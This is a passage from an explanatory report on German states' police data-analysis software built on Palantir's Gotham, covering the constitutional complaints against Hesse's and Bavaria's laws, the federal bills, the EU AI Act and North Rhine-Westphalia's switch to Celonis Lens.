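Hesse's law now names the data sources, which the old law did not, but the categories are wide. Messages between forces can contain information that originally came from an intelligence service or the federal asylum office, and a seized phone can contain almost anything, including intimate photographs. Kurz and colleagues also object to the use of health data. Under a recent change in Hessian law, psychiatric hospitals must tell the police when they are about to release certain patients they had held as a danger to others, and must pass on everything needed to assess the risk. The CCC wants a ban on using this information in the analysis.

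Bavaria responded with a law that lets police use most of the data only to protect the most important interests and limits them to fewer sources in other cases. Moini objects that even the shorter list of sources includes the case-processing system, which holds data on witnesses and victims. The general rules on purpose limitation still apply, but Article 61a does not carry over the duty to label data. Without a label showing how police obtained a record, an officer will struggle to know whether the law allows its reuse. Baden-Württemberg's law goes further on paper by excluding uninvolved people, but this works only if police label everyone's role correctly.

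### How much danger the police need

The more severely an analysis interferes with people's rights, the higher the threshold for using it, so much of the argument about Bavaria is over whether the state's limits really make the analysis less intrusive.

"Impending danger" is a category in Bavarian police law that applies earlier than a conventional danger. Suppose a farm supplier reports that a stranger paid cash for a suspicious quantity of fertiliser. The police suspect preparations for a bombing but do not know who the buyer is. On the GFF's reading, this could be enough for an analysis in Bavaria. But the court requires an identifiable danger for a serious interference, and here the facts do not yet point to anyone in particular.

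Bavaria can reply that its law bans self-learning systems, allows only trained staff to use the software and shows them only results that match their search terms. If these limits make the interference less serious, the court's scale allows a lower threshold for protecting particularly weighty interests such as life. This would help Bavaria defend the first power, but not the third where the police want to protect property, because even a milder analysis requires an identifiable danger if the interest is less weighty. The GFF has a fallback argument against the second and third powers in case the court accepts that Bavaria has reduced the interference.

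The second power resembles the temporary conditions that the court set for Hesse in 2023. Both use the same federal list of particularly serious crimes and require that similar crimes are likely to follow. But the court also required a danger to life, limb or the state, whereas the list includes crimes against property. Moini also objects that the Bundestag could extend the powers of the Bavarian police by adding an offence to the list, because Bavaria refers to whichever version is current.

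Hesse also lets fewer officers see larger parts of the data, and it allows more complex analysis when the occasion is more serious. The GFF complains that the parliament left essential rules to the police, although the court lets authorities settle only technical details. The CCC thinks the police could easily get around Hesse's general principles by bundling wide access rights together for convenience.

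### Whether the merged pool is itself an interference

Botta's objection to the permanent pool applies even before an officer searches it. The police could link databases for a single search and separate them again afterwards, but the laws do not require this. The existing and planned laws also set no threshold for adding a person's data to the pool and no limit on how long the data stay there, except that in Hesse phone traffic data should normally stay for only two years. For Botta, this alone makes the laws unconstitutional.

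Here too, the ministries' general answer is that the police already held these records and that joining them collects nothing new. The court treated a search that finds no match as less serious, but the pool of records remains after the search. Kurz and colleagues add that the software re-analyses the pool whenever its contents change.

This matters in Hesse, where the police, according to NDR and WDR, kept loading the same data into Hessendata after the ruling and only hid some of the hits from its roughly 2,000 users. If only searches count, hiding hits is a real restriction, because users cannot act on hits they cannot see, but if Botta is right, it does not protect the people whose data is in the pool. The court has not decided this question.

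### Self-learning systems and the EU AI Act

Hesse lifted its restrictions on artificial intelligence on 13 December 2024. According to the official reasons for the change, AI should widen the uses of Hessendata. As a safeguard, the law allows only methods that work reliably and are largely free of errors and discrimination. The CCC argues that today's large language models could not meet this standard, because they make too many mistakes and their results are hard to reproduce. If so, the law excludes some of the AI it was meant to allow. The CCC also warns against training a system on police files. People have a right to have false data corrected or deleted, but nobody can fully remove a record from a model trained on it.

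Bavaria forbids self-learning systems. The GFF considers the ban unclear and too narrow, because a complicated algorithm can produce results that nobody can retrace even if it isn't self-learning. The GFF also assumes that VeRA has AI functions, since Gotham does. Palantir advertises Gotham as "AI-powered", while Baden-Württemberg's ministry says that AI is in principle not possible with the version it ordered. The company and the ministry may mean different things by "AI". Their disagreement matters less to the constitutional complaint than it seems, because the court judges what the statute allows.

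The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on AI systems that pose greater risks to people's rights, and Pfeffer concludes that police analysis tools will regularly count as high-risk. The police may still use a high-risk system, but it must meet special requirements for accuracy, robustness and IT security, including after every substantial change. If Baden-Württemberg's ministry is right that its platform contains no AI, these duties do not apply.

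Kurz and colleagues regard the Hesse police as the provider of Hessendata because the force runs a modified version of Gotham. As the provider, the police would have to document their reasons if they considered Hessendata not to be high-risk. It is unclear whether the police or Palantir would be responsible for a fault after an update. The CCC also suggests that the act could ban searches made without a specific reason, but it does not say which of the act's bans would apply.

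### The complaints before the court

Two of the new state laws are under challenge, both by the GFF. The GFF lists a third complaint, against North Rhine-Westphalia, as closed.

| Law | Filed | Main argument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia (1 BvR 1908/22) | October 2022 | The police could analyse too much data from too many sources to prevent crimes | Court declined to hear it in February 2026 |
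| Hesse, new section 25a (1 BvR 1557/24) | June 2024 | The parliament did not effectively limit the analysis and left essential rules to the police | Pending |
| Bavaria, Article 61a | 23 July 2025 | Every version of the power is a serious interference, the thresholds are too low, and regular outside checks are missing | Pending |

The refusal in February 2026 left open whether North Rhine-Westphalia's law is constitutional, because the state had already rewritten the provisions that the GFF attacked and the court has not reviewed the new ones. In the Hessian case, the court has sent the complaint to the other parties, and the CCC submitted its statement on 27 March 2026. The eight complainants in Bavaria are active in politics or the fan scene, and police have often taken measures against them. No hearing or ruling in either pending case had become public by early December 2026.

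### The federal bills

The Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police may soon get similar powers. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026), from March, would add a section 9b on automated data analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office Act. In April the federal bar, BRAK, commented on this draft and two others, on international terrorism and criminal procedure, in its *Stellungnahme Nr. 21* (2026). The Bundesregierung sent its bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, on 1 May and marked it especially urgent. The Bundestag scheduled its first debate on the digital powers for 8 July, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag berät über neue Digitalbefugnisse für die Polizei* (2026).

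The criminal procedure bill would change the most for the states, whose police acts cover prevention. It would let investigators use automated data analysis to solve past crimes. State authorities could choose whether to introduce the analysis, and according to the Bundestag's printed version of the bill, the states could not yet quantify the cost. Brüning (2026), in *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall*, criticises the thresholds as too low and objects that investigators would not need a judge's approval.

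In *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, Rohrbach (2026) finds nothing in the federal police bills to stop officers from searching much more data than they need. The bills also leave open how to prevent discrimination, keep humans in control and give people an effective legal remedy. The GFF (2026) objects to another power in the package that would let both federal forces use large amounts of police data, some of it highly sensitive, to develop and train IT systems.

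No final vote on the three bills had been reported by early December 2026. They are easy to confuse with a separate reform of the Federal Police Act, which passed the Bundestag and the Bundesrat on 25 September, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026).

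## Whether European police should depend on Palantir

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the laws of Hesse and Hamburg and left the choice of supplier to governments. The two questions are separate, and a state can get either one wrong. The dispute over Palantir as a supplier is mostly about digital sovereignty, which is a state's ability to run, check and replace the technology it depends on without being bound to a foreign supplier.

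### The case for staying

Police forces that have Gotham say it works and they would miss it. *Das Überwachungsimperium* (2025), an article in the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, quotes the Bavarian criminal police office as saying that inquiries that sometimes took several days now take a few minutes. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) reports that Herbert Reul, the interior minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, speaks of weeks rather than days. Both are customers' estimates, but even politicians who want to leave Palantir rarely dispute that the police need such a program. *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software* (Schalamon, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Reul called it "mad" to give up modern technology for preventing crime and, in the same statement, demanded a European alternative.

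When the states signed their contracts, they saw no equivalent to Palantir's software. Only Palantir had met the requirements of Bavaria's tender, and Baden-Württemberg relied on that result. According to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the state's interior ministry told the police technology office on 18 October 2024 to build on Bavaria's contract. By then that contract was more than two and a half years old, and rivals had had time to catch up. But the product North Rhine-Westphalia has now chosen came onto the market only in October 2026.

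Supporters also point out that the police run Gotham on their own servers. Palantir says its customers alone control the data and that transferring them to the United States is technically impossible. Bavaria had Fraunhofer SIT, an IT security institute, review the source code because it did not want to rely on the company's word.

### What a source code review can establish

Source code is the text that programmers write, and Palantir normally keeps its own secret. Reviewers search source code for back doors, such as a hidden user account, a function that bypasses the log, or an instruction to contact an outside address. Bavaria's police announced in 2023 that SIT had found no back doors.

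The reviewers found no back door, but that is not conclusive, because a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary programming mistake, and a large program contains many of those. The police also install a version of the program that a computer has translated from source code into machine instructions. Somebody has to confirm that this version comes from the code that SIT read, and again after every update.

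Deniz Kurku, a Social Democrat in Lower Saxony's parliament, raised the problem of updates at a hearing on 12 March 2026 (transcript in Niedersächsischer Landtag, *Niederschrift über die 100*, 2026). The state's data protection commissioner, Denis Lehmkemper, replied that if a supplier added components that the law or the contract did not cover, the state would have to switch them off. This is a good rule, but the state can apply it only if somebody notices the change.

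A clean review is evidence that the software doesn't leak data, but it doesn't show whether the links the software suggests are correct or how hard the program would be to replace. Critics of Palantir often treat data leaks and dependence on the company as the same problem.

### Whether data could leave the system

Police data could leave over a network, with a member of Palantir's staff, or because a US authority demanded it.

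The network is the easiest route for data leaks to close off. If the servers have no outside connection, a back door cannot send data out. This is more reassuring than a code review because the police control it themselves and don't have to trust the supplier.

A supplier's staff are harder to exclude, as the Danish consultants' access to POL-INTEL shows. Any supplier's technicians would need some access, so replacing Palantir would not remove this risk.

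The legal worry concerns American laws such as the CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities order certain American technology companies to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad. If Palantir holds no copy of the police files and cannot reach the servers, it has little to hand over. Monroy reports a narrower concern, that US intelligence agencies could in individual cases make Palantir disclose certain activities of its government clients. This is more plausible, since a company that maintains a system knows which databases a police force has connected and which functions it has requested. A foreign intelligence service might find that information useful even without access to police records.

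No leak of German police records through Gotham had become public by early December 2026, but few outsiders have checked. Lehmkemper told the hearing that he was worried about whether data handled through a non-European supplier would stay in Europe. He added that his office had not checked Palantir's system and might not be able or allowed to. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Almanya'da KRV polisi, ABD'li Palantir yerine yerli yazılım kullanacak*, data protection experts and Palantir's European competitors are among those who fear access by US intelligence. The competitors stand to gain if police avoid Palantir, but their fear may still be justified.

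### How hard it is to leave

The evidence for dependence is much stronger, because it comes from the customers. Bavaria's interior ministry says it cannot do without VeRA until a sovereign solution is available. According to European Cloud (2026), Baden-Württemberg's contract has no exit clause, so the state would owe the full €25 million even if it cancelled. The website also reports that the state's interior ministry, then run by the Christian Democrats (CDU), signed without informing the CDU's coalition partner, the Greens. Oliver Hildenbrand, a Green member of the state parliament, said in November 2025 that his party would rather not have the contract but did not want to withhold the tool from the police for years.

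Simon Egbert's *Palantir und digitale Souveränität* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) traces police dependence on a supplier to a tangle of IT systems that has grown over many years and to rising pressure to analyse data faster. A finished platform appeals to the police because they don't have to untangle those systems first. They then come to depend on the supplier, its technology and everything that develops around it.

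Suppose a police force wants to replace Gotham after using it for ten years. The original records are still in the source databases, so another program can load them again. But officers have also marked names in thousands of messages by hand, confirmed matches and saved charts, and the longer the force waits to switch, the more of this work it has to move. Gotham's model may have a link for "was the passenger in", while the new program has only "is connected to". Somebody has to decide what happens to those links, reconnect every database and retrain the users while the police keep working.

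Dependence also gives the supplier, or its government, a means of pressure. Lehmkemper said the state must make sure that nobody outside can switch the system off. Palantir may be unable to switch off software that runs on police servers, but it could stop delivering updates. Without them, a program that reads many databases gradually fails as those databases change. Anadolu Ajansı reports that European governments, led by France and Germany, warn that relying too heavily on US security technology could be used as political leverage.

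The politics of Palantir's leaders bear on whether a German state could count on the company in a conflict with Washington. In April 2026 its chief executive, Alex Karp, published 22 theses on technology and power, which Monroy reads as a call to subordinate democratic principles to a world order controlled by technology corporations and AI weapons. Peter Thiel, a co-founder and major shareholder, has supported Donald Trump and, according to Monroy, has said that he rejects democracy as a form of government. Human rights groups also criticise the company's work for US immigration enforcement and the Israeli army. None of this is evidence of a fault in Gotham, but some politicians simply don't want to pay the company.

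### What parliaments can check

Ulrich Kelber, who was the federal data protection commissioner when the court held its hearing in 2022, argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* (2026) that the software shifts power from citizens to the state, and from the democratically controlled state to private companies, in the worst case to companies outside Europe. He wants clear red lines and open systems that independent experts can check and that are subject only to European law.

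The constitution requires ministers to answer to parliament for what their departments do, a duty the debate has mostly ignored. Nicklas (2026) argues in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht* that ministers can do this only if the executive itself understands how its software works. If a deputy asks why the program connected a witness to a murder suspect and only the supplier's engineers know, the minister cannot give a real answer, and the deputy cannot judge whatever answer the minister gives. Confidential contracts make this problem worse.

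A ministry could reply that no minister understands the code of every program in the department, and that it is enough for civil servants to understand it. Nicklas's standard would allow that, as long as somebody inside the executive has the knowledge. But the standard would apply to any closed program, including one made in Munich or Paris.

### What the governments chose

The table draws on Monroy for North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg, the Bayerische Staatszeitung for Bavaria, Frankfurter Rundschau's *Hessen wohl vor Ausstieg aus Palantir* for Hesse, and heise online's *Palantir under pressure* for Lower Saxony.

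| State | Contract with Palantir | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Ends in October 2027; €39 million over the whole term | Replacing Gotham with Lens, made by Celonis |
| Hesse | Ends in 2027 | Minister open to a European product, no replacement announced |
| Bavaria | Ends in April 2027, with up to four one-year extensions | One more year seems necessary |
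| Baden-Württemberg | Runs until 2030; about €25 million | Going live while looking for an alternative |
| Lower Saxony | None | Interior minister rejects Palantir |

North Rhine-Westphalia is the first German state to replace Palantir. Its interior ministry announced on 24 November 2026 that Celonis, a Munich software company, had won a Europe-wide tender with Lens, a program that combines data from existing systems and shows connections between people and events. The contract runs for at most seven years. Lens will run entirely on the police's own infrastructure, and the ministry says it costs less than Gotham but has not published the price. In the announcement, Reul said the state had found a German supplier that "offers exactly what we need", and that investigators would not lose the technology. He wants to keep working closely with Palantir until the handover (Bech-Nielsen, 2026, *Tysk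 politi dropper kontroversiell Palantir- krigsprogramvare*).

Palantir protested to the broadcaster WDR that the state was entrusting Germans' safety to unproven applications that could not compete outside Germany, and that politicians were confusing digital sovereignty with a supplier's German origin. The company also warned of security risks, Schmalenberg reports in *Palantir kritisiert Polizeisoftware-Vergabe in NRW an Celonis*. The party groups in the state parliament rejected the criticism, Schmalenberg reports in *NRW-Fraktionen wehren sich gegen Kritik von Palantir*.

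Palantir has a point about Lens's lack of a track record. Celonis presented Lens only at the end of October, and this is its first order in Germany. The state has about eleven months to find out whether Lens works. Palantir also said that it had not bid in any German security tender since 2022. If so, Lens won against other bidders without competing against Gotham, and its price is lower only in comparison with the old contract, because Palantir made no new offer.

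The objection about sovereignty is partly right too. Running Lens on police servers is not in itself an improvement, because Gotham already runs on them. A German company can also be sold, and a police force can become just as dependent on it over seven years. The reported terms cover where Lens will run but not who may inspect its code or how the police could later move to another product. By Kelber's standard, terms on inspection and switching matter as much as where the supplier is based.

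Hesse, which bought Gotham first, may be the next to leave. Its interior minister, Roman Poseck, said in August 2026 that he was "very open" to a European solution once the contract ends, and that many promising products could now match Palantir. The Frankfurter Rundschau also cites political reasons, namely the growing criticism of Thiel's views and the position of the SPD, which now governs with the CDU and would find an extension hard to accept. By late September Poseck sounded more cautious about timing. *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir* (Rath, 2026) reported that he was willing to leave but that the competing program still had to improve.

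Bavaria also says it wants to become more independent in the long run. In September its interior ministry said one more year of VeRA currently seemed necessary, and the award to Celonis two months later did not change its position. The options in the contract would let the state keep using VeRA until April 2031, which makes it easy to wait for a better product but also to keep putting off a replacement.

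Baden-Württemberg is starting to use Palantir's Gotham, which its government already wants to replace. The ministry had aimed to go live in the second quarter of 2026. On 3 December, Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Warum Baden-Württemberg zunächst weiter an Palantir festhält* reported that the software should be ready by the end of the year, while the state examines alternatives. The Greens and the CDU want to find a European replacement by 2030. The SPD wants to stop using Palantir at once, and the state's data protection commissioner, Tobias Keber, considers its use questionable despite the contract. Stopping now would save little money if European Cloud is right about the exit clause, but the police would avoid building up work in Gotham that they must later move.

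**Lower Saxony**, governed by the SPD and the Greens, never bought the software. Its interior minister, Daniela Behrens, has called Palantir "unmanageable" and not an option. The opposition CDU asked the government to create a legal basis for analysis software and to consult the states that use Palantir. Lehmkemper advised the deputies to write down what the police need before surveying the market. He thought a European system might do less at first but would be more stable and independent. As far as he knew, the interior ministers had agreed that states with such systems would keep them and that no others would add one for the time being.

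### The federal government and the French alternative

The federal interior ministry has not bought a complete platform for the Federal Criminal Police Office or the Federal Police. According to heise online's *Phantom Palantir*, it wants to assemble the functions from separate modules under P20, the joint federal and state programme to modernise police IT. In principle, the police could replace one module without replacing the rest, which would reduce the dependence that Egbert describes. But this approach takes longer, and the ministry was still reviewing the technical design.

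Germany's interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, has not ruled out Palantir, although much of the governing coalition and several security authorities prefer European products. The Federal Criminal Police Office and parts of the armed forces have said they worry about leaks of sensitive data and losing control of critical infrastructure.

heise online's *BfV Buys European Palantir Alternative* reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has already bought ArgonOS, a program from the French company ChapsVision that links databases, displays networks of people and searches public sources. ChapsVision's German partner is Rola, whose own product Hesse's police looked at in 2016 before they bought Gotham. People inside the agency say its trial of ArgonOS went well. France's domestic intelligence service, which decided to switch from Palantir, also uses the software, and ChapsVision says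 it is talking to almost every European government, including Denmark's, whose police still use Palantir. The German agency's choice shows that a serious European product exists, but not that it would suit a police force, because an intelligence agency works under different laws and with different files.

### What changes with the supplier

Not all the civil rights groups that opposed Palantir have welcomed the switch. Tom Jennissen of the association Digitale Gesellschaft told the newspaper *nd* that the core problem is automated data processing, and that changing the provider will not in itself improve things. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia will still combine their own files with sources such as the weapons register and residents' registration data, and witnesses in those files will be no better off because the software comes from a Munich company.

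Legally, Jennissen is right. The thresholds and limits that the court set in 2023 apply to any program, and the pending complaints against Hesse and Bavaria would raise the same questions even if both states bought Lens. In Lower Saxony, for example, the government rejects Palantir, but section 45a of its police bill would allow automated data analysis. Lehmkemper told the deputies that this section was inadequate whichever software the police used. He objected that the software stores data by person and object rather than by case, so citizens may come to feel that the police keep profiles of them.

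Mona Neubaur, the Green economics minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, calls the switch a contribution to digital sovereignty. The SPD, which has criticised the use of Palantir since the trial phase in 2020, thinks it is long overdue. Lehmkemper expects the data protection risks of a European system to be considerably easier to control. A second supplier also lets the other states compare Gotham with an alternative and negotiate from a stronger position. If Bavaria extends its contract by only one year, it will have to decide again in spring 2028, by which time the police in North Rhine-Westphalia should have used Lens for about six months.
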